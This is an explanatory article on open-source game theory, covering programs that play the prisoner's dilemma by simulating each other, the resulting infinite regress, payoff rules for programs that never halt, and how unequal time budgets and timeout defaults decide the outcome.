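# Programs that decide by simulating each other: infinite regress, unequal time budgets and timeout defaults

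## What does it mean for a program to decide by simulating its opponent?

Open-source game theory studies games in which people or organisations submit computer programs to play for them, and each program can read the others' source code before it moves. Having the source code also lets a program run its opponent. A program decides by simulation when it runs its opponent's program and uses the result to choose its own move. Much of the literature develops this idea using the prisoner's dilemma.

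### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, in Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, describes the choice with money: each player either takes $1 or gives the other player $3, and each cares only about their own total. Giving is cooperation and taking is defection. If both give, both go home with 3. If one takes while the other gives, the taker has 4 and the giver has nothing. If both take, each has 1. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, sets out the same numbers as a table, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

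| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 points by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives player 1 one more point in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating, and the same holds for player 2. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. It leaves both players with 1 point when both could have had 3. Repeating the game can solve this problem, since players can punish a defection in a later round, but here they play only once.

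### The program game

In the program game the players no longer choose moves. They choose programs, and play runs as follows.

1. Each player writes a program and submits it.
2. Each program receives the other program's source code as input.
3. Each program runs on that input and outputs a move, cooperate or defect.
4. The two moves determine the players' payoffs, by the table above.

The notation *p*(*q*) means the move that program *p* outputs when its input is the source code of *q*. If player 1 submits *p* and player 2 submits *q*, the moves are *p*(*q*) and *q*(*p*), and player 1's payoff is *u*₁(*p*(*q*), *q*(*p*)), where *u*₁ is read from the payoff table. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) defines the outcome the same way in one line of Python. The definition works only if both runs halt. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004)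 ensures this by using a programming language without loops, while *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) admits only programs that halt on one another.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game: a pair of programs from which neither player gains by submitting a different program alone. For player 1 the condition is

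*u*₁(*p*(*q*), *q*(*p*)) ≥ *u*₁(*p*′(*q*), *q*(*p*′)) for every program *p*′,

and player 2 has a matching one. Note that *p*′ appears twice on the right. In the ordinary game, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting leaves the other player's move where it was. Here a player who switches programs also changes what the other program reads, and so may change its move as well. The argument for dominance assumed that the opponent's move stays fixed, and it no longer goes through.

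Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in the program game, which also adds new ones. If both players submit the unconditional defector, a program that ignores its input and always defects, neither gains by switching, because no program earns more than 1 against it.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this setting could model AI agents and the people who design them, smart contracts (agreements written as code that executes them), and prompts that people write and a language model interprets. In the last case, the prompt is the program, and anyone who has the prompt and the model can run it. Oesterheld's example in Filan's interview is a charity that publishes the code of the AI system managing its donations. Critch and colleagues add the example of companies that can read each other's bylaws. In *Evaluating LLMs in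 Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) ran such games between language models. The models wrote Python programs that received each other's code, then revised them from round to round.

Full mutual access is still a demanding assumption. Duclaux and colleagues point out that outsiders can often query a deployed model without seeing its weights, the learned numbers that fix its behaviour. Trading firms let their algorithms play against each other for large sums, but they have good reason to keep the code secret, since one firm's gain is mostly another's loss. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) treats read access as the limiting case of the partial knowledge agents usually have about each other, and as the easiest case to analyse.

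### A program that has its own source code

To simulate how an opponent will treat it, a program must give the opponent's program a copy of its own source code. Most simply, the organiser of the game passes every program its own source code as a second input. Oesterheld assumes this, and notes that the same results hold without it, because a program can be written as a quine, which reproduces its own source code.

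A quine stores a piece of text that contains all the rest of its code, with a gap where the stored text itself belongs. Its instructions fill the gap with a quoted copy of the stored text, which produces the program's complete source. An ordinary quine prints this source, but a program in a program game can compare it with another text or pass it to a simulation. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that general-purpose programming languages allow this kind of self-reference, so what follows holds whichever of the two arrangements the organiser picks.

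### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The first program that researchers proposed for this game treats the opponent's source code purely as text. It cooperates if that code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else meets a defection and gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium, as Tennenholtz proved. But if one file contains an extra space where the language ignores spaces, both programs find a mismatch and defect, and each player gets 1, even though the programs still do the same job. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) report in *Program equilibrium* that J. V. Howard had noticed the problem of added spaces in 1988. Two programmers who work independently will hardly ever produce identical files, and Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*,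 judged this equilibrium fragile and unlikely to come about in practice.

Tennenholtz extended the exact-copy idea to show that programs of this type can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure while the others punish them. In the table above, that minimum is 1. Oesterheld gives Filan the example of a pair of programs in which one cooperates 60 per cent of the time and the other always does. With the payoffs used here, the first player averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4 and the second 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8. The second player still has no reason to switch, since any other program brings punishment and a payoff of at most 1. However, this means that a program is punished even if it differs from the expected one in harmless ways.

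Comparing programs by their behaviour instead of their text fails as a general method because, as Van der Hoek and colleagues explain, no algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether the two behave alike. But a player in a one-shot game needs to know much less than that. The only part of the opponent's behaviour that affects the payoffs is what it does in this game against this program, and the direct way to find out is to run it.

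### The naive FairBot

The naive FairBot does exactly that.

```
naive_fairbot(opponent):
    result = run opponent on the source code of naive_fairbot
    return result
```

The run in the second line is a simulation. It produces a value inside the naive FairBot's own computation, and no payoff depends on it directly. The opponent makes its real move in a separate run. Both runs take the naive FairBot's source code as input, so an opponent whose output depends only on its input will give the same answer in both.

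The unconditional cooperator ignores its input and always cooperates, so simulating it returns "cooperate". The naive FairBot then cooperates too, and each player gets 3. Simulating the unconditional defector returns "defect", so the naive FairBot defects and each player gets 1. The naive FairBot does what its author wanted in both games, since it rewards cooperation and a defector gains nothing from it. Extra spaces and differences in programming style no longer matter, because only the output counts. Cooper and colleagues see another practical advantage, which is that a program can simulate an opponent that nobody understands, such as a large neural network.

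The naive FairBot has to give the simulated opponent FairBot's own code as input, so that the opponent can't distinguish the simulation from the real game by its input. The post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a variant that avoids nested simulations by running the opponent against an unconditional cooperator. The variant cooperates if the opponent cooperates in that simulation. An opponent can defeat this test by checking whether its input is a program that ignores its opponents, which lets it cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

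As long as the opponent's program is deterministic and halts, a game against the naive FairBot can end only in mutual cooperation, where both players get 3, or mutual defection, where both get 1. A player who knows that the other side has submitted a naive FairBot therefore does best to cooperate. This makes the naive FairBot a good program to publish first. If player 1 commits to it, player 2 can respond with the unconditional cooperator, and both get 3.

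However, that pair is not a program equilibrium, because player 1 could replace the naive FairBot with the unconditional defector and collect 4 from player 2's cooperator. When the players submit at the same time, cooperation is stable only if both programs cooperate conditionally. The exact-copy program is conditional, but it defects against the naive FairBot, both in the simulation and in the real game, because their texts differ. The naive FairBot therefore defects too, and each player gets 1.

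### Random numbers and time

Some programs choose at random, so simulating them predicts their moves less reliably. The usual model is a deterministic program that takes a random string as an additional input. Oesterheld uses an endless string of random bits, so a program can cooperate with probability 1/8 by cooperating only when its first three bits are all 0. Cooper and colleagues use a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, so a program can act with probability ε by checking whether a number in the sequence is below ε. The program's code, the opponent's code and the random string together determine the move.

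To simulate a randomized program, the simulator has to supply a random string for it to read. Unless the players share their random numbers, this will not be the string that the opponent reads in the real game. If the opponent cooperates with probability *q*, the simulation returns "cooperate" with probability *q*, and the real move is an independent draw with the same odds. At *q* = 1/2, each of the four combinations of simulated and real moves occurs a quarter of the time. The naive FairBot therefore sometimes cooperates with an opponent that defects, which could never happen if the opponent were deterministic.

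Always cooperating is still the best reply to the naive FairBot. In the money version of the game, the opponent receives $3 when the naive FairBot cooperates, which happens with probability *q*, and $1 when it defects, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. The opponent's average payoff is 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*, which is highest at *q* = 1.

The three lines of pseudocode also leave out time. A program's running time is the number of steps it takes, where a step is one elementary operation such as adding two numbers or comparing two characters. If the opponent counts to a million and then cooperates, the naive FairBot waits through the whole count before it cooperates. A more cautious program sets a time budget, which limits how long the simulation may run, and a timeout default, which is the move it plays if the simulation has not finished by then. *A failed solution to open-source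 game theory* describes one such program, BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent playing against BudgetBot for at most one second, copies the resulting move if there is one, and otherwise defects.

If the simulator's time limit is set in seconds, the result depends on the machine's speed and on what else it is running. One reader, commenting under the post, suggests limiting the number of computation steps instead, under the name "gas", which gives the same result on every machine. Either kind of limit loses some information. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the simulator cannot distinguish a program that counts to a million and cooperates from one that counts to a million and defects, so it plays its timeout default against both. Without a limit, it always finds the move of an opponent that halts, but two naive FairBots playing each other never halt.

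## Why do two programs that copy each other never answer, and what are they then paid?

Take two naive FairBots, A and B, each of which runs the other and copies the result. The real run of A, in the notation A(B), unfolds like this:

```
A(B)               the real run of A
  B(A)             simulation 1: A runs B to get its move
    A(B)           simulation 2: the simulated B runs A to get its move
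      B(A)         simulation 3: the simulated A runs B to get its move
        ...
```

At every level, the program is on its second line, which starts a simulation. The third line returns a move, but the program reaches it only after the simulation finishes, and no simulation ever does. To see why, suppose that A(B) finished after *t* steps. Simulation 1 would have to finish before that, because A(B) depends on its result, and simulation 2 would have to finish before simulation 1, so it would take fewer than *t* steps. But simulation 2 is the same program on the same input as the real run, so it would take exactly *t* steps. This is a contradiction, so A(B) never finishes, and neither does B(A). On a physical computer, each unfinished call takes up memory, so the run eventually crashes without returning a move.

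Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this an infinite regress in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and use proofs instead of simulation. A chain of simulations ends if some program in it answers without starting another simulation. Any rule that makes this happen is a form of grounding, and the naive FairBot has none. Two programs that each run the other against the unconditional cooperator do finish, because the unconditional cooperator runs nothing. A reader of *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, a 2013 thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, therefore overstated the problem by arguing that no program ever finishes if every program starts by running its opponent on some example.

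### The regress is not the halting problem

The halting problem is the task of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program ever finishes on that input. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (2025) notes among its definitions that no algorithm does this correctly in every case, but particular cases can still be easy. The argument about *t* steps showed that two naive FairBots run forever. Another reader of the same thread confused the general problem with this particular case when writing that the halting problem makes perfect simulation impossible anyway.

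A solution to the halting problem would not have helped either. Suppose a checker always finishes and correctly answers whether a given program halts on a given input. Let A and B be improved FairBots. Each consults the checker about its opponent, defects if the answer is "never halts", and otherwise runs the opponent and copies the result. There are three cases.

- The checker answers that both programs halt. Then each runs the other, the regress starts, and neither halts.
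- The checker answers that neither halts. Then both defect at once, so both halt.
- The checker answers that one halts and the other doesn't, say that B halts and A doesn't. Then B defects at once. A runs B, copies the defection and halts.

The checker is wrong every time, so it cannot exist. The regress therefore proves that the halting problem is unsolvable, and does not depend on that result.

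It is far easier to tell whether a program finishes within 1,000 steps than whether it ever finishes, since anyone can run it for 1,000 steps and see. But the check itself takes time, and *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* points out that the question is undecidable again if the checker has to finish within the same limit as the program it checks.

Duclaux and colleagues make a step limit part of their definition of a move. Because programs may simulate each other, the structure of the code doesn't guarantee that a run ends, so they give the evaluator a number called fuel, which limits how far it can go. A program plays a move if the evaluator returns that move with some amount of fuel, and adding fuel never changes a move that has been returned. Two naive FairBots have no move under this definition, because each nested simulation uses some of the fuel and, whatever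 the amount, it runs out before any simulation returns.

### Two answers fit the code

A's code requires A's move to match B's, and B's code requires B's move to match A's. Both conditions hold if both programs cooperate or if both defect, so the code doesn't determine whether the players get 3 each or 1 each.

People have argued for choosing the better of the two solutions. Barasz and colleagues trace one such argument to Rapoport in the 1960s. Two fully rational players in the same situation will reach the same decision, so each should compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperate. The naive FairBot has no code for reasoning about the two equations from outside like this. It only runs its opponent, and that run never reaches either solution.

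The organiser could solve the equations instead. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge proposed something similar, a search for combinations of moves that satisfy every program's condition at once. Barasz and colleagues object that there may be several such combinations, or none. If A copies B while B plays the opposite of A, no pair of moves satisfies both *a* = *b* and *b* ≠ *a*. The organiser would still need another rule to pick a result.

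### If one player moves second

The difficulty disappears if one of the moves doesn't depend on the other. Suppose player 1 moves first and player 2 has submitted a program that copies player 1's move. Neither player has to simulate the other, because player 1 has already moved when the program runs. The condition *b* = *a* still holds, but player 1 now chooses *a* freely and does best to cooperate.

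This works only if player 2 has committed to copying. If player 2 could still choose after seeing player 1 cooperate, player 2 would defect and get 4. In the program game, both players have committed to their programs, but neither moves second. Each naive FairBot needs the other's move before it can make its own, so the rules have to cover the case where no move arrives.

### Keeping silent programs out

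Tennenholtz's loop-free language avoids that case. Its programs can assign values, compare files and branch with if-then-else. Banning loops isn't enough on its own, since the naive FairBot has no loop in its three lines and still runs forever because it runs another program that runs it in turn. The language must also lack any instruction for running the opponent, so that nobody can write a naive FairBot in it.

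For richer languages, Tennenholtz adds in a footnote that a program must reach a move whatever the other programs are. He calls this straightforward, but because of the halting problem, no organiser can check it for every program that someone might submit. A language that guarantees that every program ends would solve this, for example one that fixes the number of passes through each loop before the loop begins. When someone in the LessWrong thread asked about such a language, the reply was that programs written in it could not simulate arbitrary valid opponents. The players would therefore lose simulation as well as the regress.

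In another footnote, Tennenholtz sets a penalty for programs that are faulty or don't always produce a move. Whoever submits such a program gets a very low payoff, and everyone else gets a very high one. Two naive FairBots would both incur the penalty. A naive FairBot would incur it even against the unconditional cooperator, where it answers almost immediately, because it never answers against some other opponents. The penalty depends only on the program itself, so an opponent can't be designed to trigger it.

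Cooper and colleagues allow a much wider range of programs and leave the payoff undefined when a pair does not halt, so two naive FairBots have no payoff to compare with 3 or 1. When they test whether a player could do better with a different program, they consider only replacements for which all the programs still halt. On its own, this restriction would let a player profit from threatening to run forever. Program T, described next, is an example.

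```
T(opponent):
    result = run opponent on the source code of T
    if result is "cooperate": return defect
    otherwise: loop forever
```

Against the unconditional cooperator, T earns 4 and its opponent earns 0. If player 2 switched to defecting, T would loop and the payoff would be undefined, so the switch is excluded from the comparison. Every replacement that halts against T cooperates, and so also earns 0. The pair therefore meets the definition of an equilibrium, even though player 2 could have secured 1 in the original game by defecting.

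For simulating programs in general, Cooper and colleagues exclude this with an extra condition. The programs must halt against each other, and they must still halt if one player substitutes any program that halts wherever the old one did. T fails this condition because it loops against the unconditional defector, which halts on every input. The naive FairBot meets the condition against the unconditional cooperator, since it halts against every program that always halts. The condition applies to pairs of programs, so it excludes two naive FairBots playing each other without banning the naive FairBot altogether.

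### Paying silent programs

The alternative is to permit programs that never halt and to assign a payoff to that outcome. The simplest version, in Oesterheld's 2022 note, allows for treating such a program as if it had played a default move, for instance defection.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, accepts any program at all and charges for the time it takes. If player *i*'s program answers after *tᵢ* steps, Fortnow multiplies that player's payoff by δ to the power *tᵢ*, where δ is slightly below 1. There are three cases:

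- If both programs answer, with moves *a*₁ and *a*₂, player *i* gets δ^*tᵢ* × *uᵢ*(*a*₁, *a*₂).
- If neither answers, both players get 0.
- If only one answers, the silent player gets 0. The other gets the best payoff that its move could have earned against any reply, with the same discount for time.

Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹², so a billion steps reduce a payoff of 3 to about 2.997. After roughly 1.1 trillion steps the payoff falls below 1, and immediate mutual defection would have been better. Fortnow prefers this to a deadline, under which an answer after an hour is fine and an answer after 61 minutes is worthless. A payoff of 0 for a program that never answers also fits the formula, because δ^*t* approaches 0 as *t* grows. The scheme requires payoffs that are never negative, which Fortnow assumes, because otherwise a losing player could reduce the loss by running longer.

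Alex Mennen used a third rule in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament between programs on LessWrong. Each program had 10 seconds, and any result other than a clear "cooperate" or "defect", including a timeout or a crash, counted as "Other". A program with that result scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if the program had defected. Mennen wanted nobody to gain by failing to halt or by making an opponent fail to halt.

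With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the three rules work out as follows.

| Rule | Silent program, if its opponent cooperates / defects | Program that cooperates / defects, if its opponent is silent | Two silent programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as defection (Oesterheld) | 4 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 each |
| Fortnow, before the discount for time | 0 / 0 | 3 / 4 | 0 each |
| "Other" in Mennen's tournament | 3 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 each |

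Two naive FairBots fall in the last column, and they are not a program equilibrium under any of the three rules. If either player had submitted the unconditional cooperator instead, both would have received 3, or very nearly 3 after Fortnow's discount.

#### Does anyone gain by not halting?

Under Fortnow's rule, a program that doesn't answer always gets 0, and one that defects immediately always gets more. Under Mennen's rule, a program that doesn't answer gets exactly one point less than one that defects, whatever the opponent does. If failing to answer counts as defection, the two get the same payoff, so a player who wants to defect may as well write a program that outputs "defect".

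These comparisons hold the opponent's move fixed, but in a program game that move may depend on the other player's program. An opponent that simulates a looping program gets no result, so its move depends on what its author wrote it to do in that case. A naive FairBot also loops, which never leaves the looping player better off than defecting would. But a program that stalls, by deliberately running past the time budget and then defecting, gets 4 points against a simulator that gives up after a while and cooperates.

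T's threat fails under all three rules. If player 2 defects in response, T loops, and player 2 gets 1 under the defection default and Mennen's rule, and almost 4 under Fortnow's. All of these payoffs are higher than the 0 player 2 gets by giving in.

#### Does anyone gain by silencing the opponent?

In Fortnow's model, a naive FairBot answers whenever its opponent does. Programs in the model must be deterministic, so an opponent that halts in the real game also halts in the naive FairBot's simulation of it.

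More careful programs are easier to keep from answering. Suppose a program V simulates its opponent twice, once against the unconditional defector and once against V itself. V cooperates only if the opponent defects in the first simulation and cooperates in the second, so that it doesn't reward programs that cooperate with everybody. No deterministic opponent can get V to cooperate and then defect against it. But an opponent can loop forever when its input is the unconditional defector and defect against everyone else. V's first simulation then never ends, so V never answers. Under Fortnow's rule the opponent gets almost 4, more than it could get by cooperating with V. Under the other two rules it gets 1.

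So Fortnow's rule rewards a player for keeping an opponent's program from answering. Fortnow did not want one player to suffer because the other's program ran for too long. Under this rule, an unconditional cooperator whose opponent loops forever gets 3, where the other two rules would give it 0. Fortnow also mentions a variant that gives the worst possible payoff for the chosen move instead of the best, and reports that the results still hold. With the payoffs used here, that variant gives a cooperator 0 and a defector 1 against a program that never answers, just as Mennen's rule does, and so removes the reward for keeping V from answering. One reader of the LessWrong thread proposed giving both players −1 whenever either program fails to halt. That would also remove the reward, but it would penalize a player who had done nothing wrong.

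Mennen's rule achieves its aim for players who care only about their own points, but in a tournament the ranking matters too. One entrant's program slept for nine seconds before defecting so that opponents that simulated it would time out. The entrant reasoned that the program would get 1 point from them either way, but they would now get 0 instead of 1. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* discusses how organisers should reward results in such tournaments.

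All three rules also require someone to establish that a program will never answer. A theorist can define the payoffs of a program that never halts, but an organiser cannot, in general, tell such a program from a slow one after an hour's wait, and will have to impose a time limit, as Mennen did. Discounting only partly helps. After enough steps, it hardly matters to the slow program's owner whether an answer ever comes, but the opponent's payoff still depends on it.

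### Fortnow's programs simulate only a deviator

Fortnow's equilibrium programs can simulate, but they never do so when both players submit the program expected of them. For mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, they reduce to this:

```
fortnow_program(opponent):
    if opponent is the agreed program: return cooperate
    result = run opponent on the source code of fortnow_program
    return the move that gives the opponent least, given result
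```

If both players submit the agreed programs, each program compares two texts and cooperates. Neither program simulates the other, so there is no regress, and each player gets 3 minus a tiny discount for the comparison. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program runs it and picks the most damaging reply to its move. If the deviating program never halts, the player who submitted it gets 0.

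In the prisoner's dilemma the most damaging reply is always to defect, so simulation adds nothing to a plain exact-copy program. Simulation matters in games where the right punishment depends on what the deviator did. In Fortnow's example, each player names an integer and the player with the larger one wins 100. The punishing program runs the deviator, finds its number and names the next integer. Fortnow shows that players using such programs can get as close as they like to a wide range of outcomes, including every one that gives both players more than they would get under punishment, provided that δ is close enough to 1.

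When slower answers earn less, a player is tempted to drop the text comparison and submit a program that always cooperates, which answers sooner. In the prisoner's dilemma this cuts the player's payoff from nearly 3 to 0, because the other program defects when the player's text doesn't match the expected one. Fortnow describes a different game in which one player can secure a payoff of 1 whatever the other does, and the agreement also gives that player 1. Punishment can't lower that payoff, so the player answers immediately to save time and the agreement collapses.

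Fortnow's programs also have the weakness of the exact-copy program, and their simulation makes it worse. If two authors independently write such programs and neither program matches the text the other checks for, each treats its opponent as a deviator and simulates it, which starts the regress again. Both players then get 0 under Fortnow's payoff rule, whereas two exact-copy programs with mismatched texts would have defected immediately and earned almost 1 each.

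## What happens when two simulating programs have different time budgets?

Fortnow describes the regress as two programs simulating each other "with neither ever willing to halt first". A time budget forces one of them to. The budgeted FairBot is a naive FairBot with two constants added, a budget *n* and a timeout default *d*:

```
budgeted_fairbot(opponent):
    run opponent on the source code of budgeted_fairbot, for at most n steps
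    if the run returned a move: return that move
    otherwise: return d
```

The limit covers the whole simulation, including any further simulations the opponent starts. Two budgeted FairBots therefore always halt against each other, and the game needs no special rule for programs that never output a move.

Theoretical work on simulating programs has mostly ignored unequal time limits. Fortnow penalizes running time but sets no deadline. Cooper and colleagues have their programs check whether a random number lies below ε, and assume that this check takes no time. Duclaux and colleagues concentrate on programs that search for proofs, and the cooperation result they quote gives both programs the same limit. We can still work out what unequal budgets do from the four lines of pseudocode above.

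### The running-time equations

Let A and B be budgeted FairBots with budgets n_A and n_B and timeout defaults d_A and d_B. Each also spends *c* steps on bookkeeping (setting up the simulation, checking whether it returned anything and outputting a move). Suppose for now that simulating one step of another program takes one step. Let t_A be the number of steps A needs to answer when it plays B, and t_B the number B needs when it plays A.

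A's simulation of B lasts t_B steps if B answers within the budget, and n_A steps if it doesn't. The same goes for B, so

t_A = min(t_B, n_A) + c

t_B = min(t_A, n_B) + c

In the top line, t_B is the length of B's simulated run, which equals the length of its real run because B is deterministic and reads the same input in both.

If B's time budget is no longer than A's (n_B ≤ n_A), B can't get an answer from its simulation of A. There are two ways it might get one, and both fail.

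- If A also got an answer from its simulation of B, then t_A = t_B + c and t_B = t_A + c. Each run would be longer than the other, which is impossible.
- If A timed out, then t_A = n_A + c. This is more than n_B, so B would have stopped its simulation before A answered.

So B always times out and plays d_B after t_B = n_B + c steps. If A's longer budget n_A is at least n_B + c, A's simulation runs long enough to reach B's default, and A copies it after n_B + 2c steps. If n_A is smaller, A also times out and plays d_A after n_A + c steps.

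The program that times out first therefore determines both moves, as long as the other program's budget is at least *c* longer. If the two programs need different amounts of bookkeeping, only B's counts towards this threshold, because A has to wait for B to finish its bookkeeping but B does not have to wait for A.

### A budget of 1,000 steps against one of 200

If n_A = 1000, n_B = 200 and c = 10, and all the bookkeeping comes before the simulation starts, the real run of B spends its first 10 steps setting up the simulation of A and the next 200 running it. The simulated A starts its own simulation of B, which starts a simulation of A, and so on. Each level takes 10 steps to set up, so about 20 simulations are nested inside one another when B's limit expires. B then discards them all and plays d_B at step 210.

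The same events occur 10 steps later in the real run of A. A finishes its setup at step 10 and starts simulating B. The simulated B plays d_B after 210 steps, within A's budget of 1,000, so A copies d_B at step 220.

The 790 steps left in A's budget made no difference. With a budget of a million steps, A would still copy d_B at step 220, because A waits only until B times out. The outcome is the same as if B moved first and A had committed to copying it, except that nobody assigned these roles. B's default acts as the first move because B's author happened to choose the smaller budget.

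If A's budget drops to 205 steps, it is still larger than B's, but B needs 210 steps to answer, so A stops simulating B five steps too early. A plays its default, d_A, at step 215. B has already played its own default, d_B, at step 210, and neither move depends on the other.

### Which default ends up being played

Each default can be cooperate or defect, which gives four pairs. The table shows the moves and payoffs for each pair, with A's first. "Much shorter" means shorter by at least *c*, and "nearly equal" means equal or differing by less than *c*.

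| Defaults of A and B | A's budget much shorter | B's budget much shorter | Budgets nearly equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | both cooperate: 3, 3 | both cooperate: 3, 3 | both cooperate: 3, 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | both cooperate: 3, 3 | both defect: 1, 1 | A cooperates, B defects: 0, 4 |
| Defect, cooperate | both defect: 1, 1 | both cooperate: 3, 3 | A defects, B cooperates: 4, 0 |
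| Defect, defect | both defect: 1, 1 | both defect: 1, 1 | both defect: 1, 1 |

Two programs with different time budgets both defect exactly when the one with the shorter budget defaults to defection. The mismatch is harmless when that program defaults to cooperation, whatever the other program's default. If both programs have the same default, the budgets don't affect the outcome, so two programs that default to defection would get 1 point each even with equal budgets.

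The worst results are in the last column, where the defaults differ but the budgets are nearly equal. One program cooperates and gets 0 while the other defects and gets 4. A naive FairBot always avoids this outcome against a deterministic opponent that halts, because it plays the same move as the opponent. A budgeted FairBot loses that protection when it times out.

Two authors who have never met could easily choose the same budget, such as 1,000 steps or one second, because people like round numbers. A mismatch would help them if their programs' defaults differ. With 1,000 steps each, the program that defaults to cooperating gets 0. If its author had chosen 990 instead, it would have stopped simulating just early enough for its opponent's simulation to show it cooperating, and both would have got 3.

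A programmer who wants mutual cooperation and expects an opponent that defaults to defection does better with a shorter time budget and a default of cooperation than with a longer budget. However, an opponent can then stall and defect, so whether to accept that risk depends on who the opponents are.

The same threat means that none of the twelve combinations is a program equilibrium. Where both programs defect, either player could switch to a program that cooperates at once. The opponent's program would finish simulating it within budget and copy the cooperation, so the player would get 3 instead of 1. Where one player gets 0, that player could make the same switch and get 3. Where both programs cooperate, at least one of them defaults to cooperation, so the other player could switch to a program that stalls until the simulation times out and then defects, and get 4.

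### Simulation is slower than the real thing

So far, each simulated step has taken one real step. In practice, a program that counts its opponent's steps usually has to run the opponent through an interpreter, which takes steps of its own to read each instruction, decode it, carry it out and check the limit. The slowdown factor *s* is the number of real steps per simulated step.

*Graph-based Interpretation of Normal Logic Programs* (2021) gives a measured example from another field. It times eight small puzzles, such as colouring a graph or placing queens on a chessboard, both directly on a logic solver and through an interpreter built on top of it. The paper reports a slowdown of two to five times. One of its timings shows a slowdown of about seven, but that comes from a run of a thousandth of a second, where rounding matters a lot. Other interpreters will have different slowdowns, but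 *s* = 3 is a reasonable estimate.

If A's budget counts A's own steps, the equations become

t_A = min(s × t_B, n_A) + c

t_B = min(s × t_A, n_B) + c

The program with the shorter budget still always times out, by the same argument as before. The change is in how much longer the other budget has to be. B answers after n_B + c of its own steps, and A needs *s* steps to simulate each of them, so A sees the answer only if

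n_A ≥ s × (n_B + c).

With n_B = 200 and c = 10, the threshold rises from 210 steps to 630 when *s* = 3. B's simulation reaches A's default only if s × (n_A + c) is at most 200. If n_A is between the two thresholds, both programs time out.

| Slowdown factor | B copies A's default | Both time out | A copies B's default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n_A up to 190 | n_A from 191 to 209 | n_A from 210 |
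| 3 | n_A up to 56 | n_A from 57 to 629 | n_A from 630 |
| 5 | n_A up to 30 | n_A from 31 to 1,049 | n_A from 1,050 |

Without a slowdown, budgets were "nearly equal" if they differed by less than 10 steps. At *s* = 3, a budget of 400 steps, twice B's, also counts as nearly equal to B's, and at *s* = 5 so do the 1,000 steps that A had at the start. The outcome with payoffs of 0 and 4 is therefore no longer rare. It occurs for any pair of programs whose defaults differ, unless one budget is more than *s* times the other. The slowdowns also multiply in longer chains of simulations, but here A only has to simulate B until B times out.

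For each player, only their own simulator's slowdown matters. Halving it roughly halves the time budget the player needs to see the answer of an opponent with a short budget. The opponent's answer stays the same, so a faster simulator raises the player's payoff from 0 to 1 if the opponent defaults to defection and the player's own program defaults to cooperation. If the defaults are reversed, it can lower the payoff from 4 to 3.

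#### Budgets in seconds

If a simulated B can read the real clock, a one-second time limit makes it give up after one real second, however slowly its instructions run. The slowdown then applies only to B's bookkeeping, and the threshold for A falls back to about n_B + s × c.

That makes the simulation less accurate. Suppose B allows one second, *s* = 3, and some program X takes 0.2 seconds to cooperate at full speed. B simulates X in 0.6 seconds and copies the cooperation. A program that simulates B playing X slows everything down by another factor of three, so X now takes 1.8 seconds. The simulated B times out after one second and plays its default, which the real B would not do against X. A simulator could correct for this by also slowing the clock that the simulated program reads, but the limit would then in effect be a step count again.

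### A cooperator that takes too long

The opponent doesn't have to simulate anything for any of this to happen. When Oesterheld explained program games to Filan, he gave the example of a program that "runs in circles 10 times and then cooperates". He pointed out that if programs cannot read each other, choosing this program over one that simply cooperates makes no real difference.

A budgeted FairBot such as B can finish simulating a slow cooperator only if s × m is at most n_B, where *m* is the number of steps the cooperator takes, *s* is the simulation slowdown and n_B is B's budget. With a budget of 200 and no slowdown, B can simulate a cooperator that takes up to 200 steps. At *s* = 3 the limit is 66 steps, so a program that needs 100 steps, half of B's budget, is too slow. If B defaults to defection, the slow cooperator gets 0 and B gets 4. Against A, which has a budget of 1,000, the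 same program gets 3.

With a longer budget, B would have finished its simulation and copied the other program's cooperation, and its payoff would have dropped from 4 to 3. So anyone who expects to face mostly slow programs that always cooperate is better off with a program that has a short time budget and defaults to defection.

But a short time budget can hurt a program whose opponent is slow and cooperates conditionally. Suppose A spends 300 steps on a calculation before it simulates B for up to 1,000 steps, and defaults to cooperation. Simulation adds no slowdown, and each program still spends 10 steps on bookkeeping. If B's budget is 200 steps, B times out during A's calculation and defects. A later simulates B, finds the defection and copies it, so each gets 1. If B's budget is 5,000 steps, A times out instead and cooperates at step 1,310. B copies it, and each gets 3.

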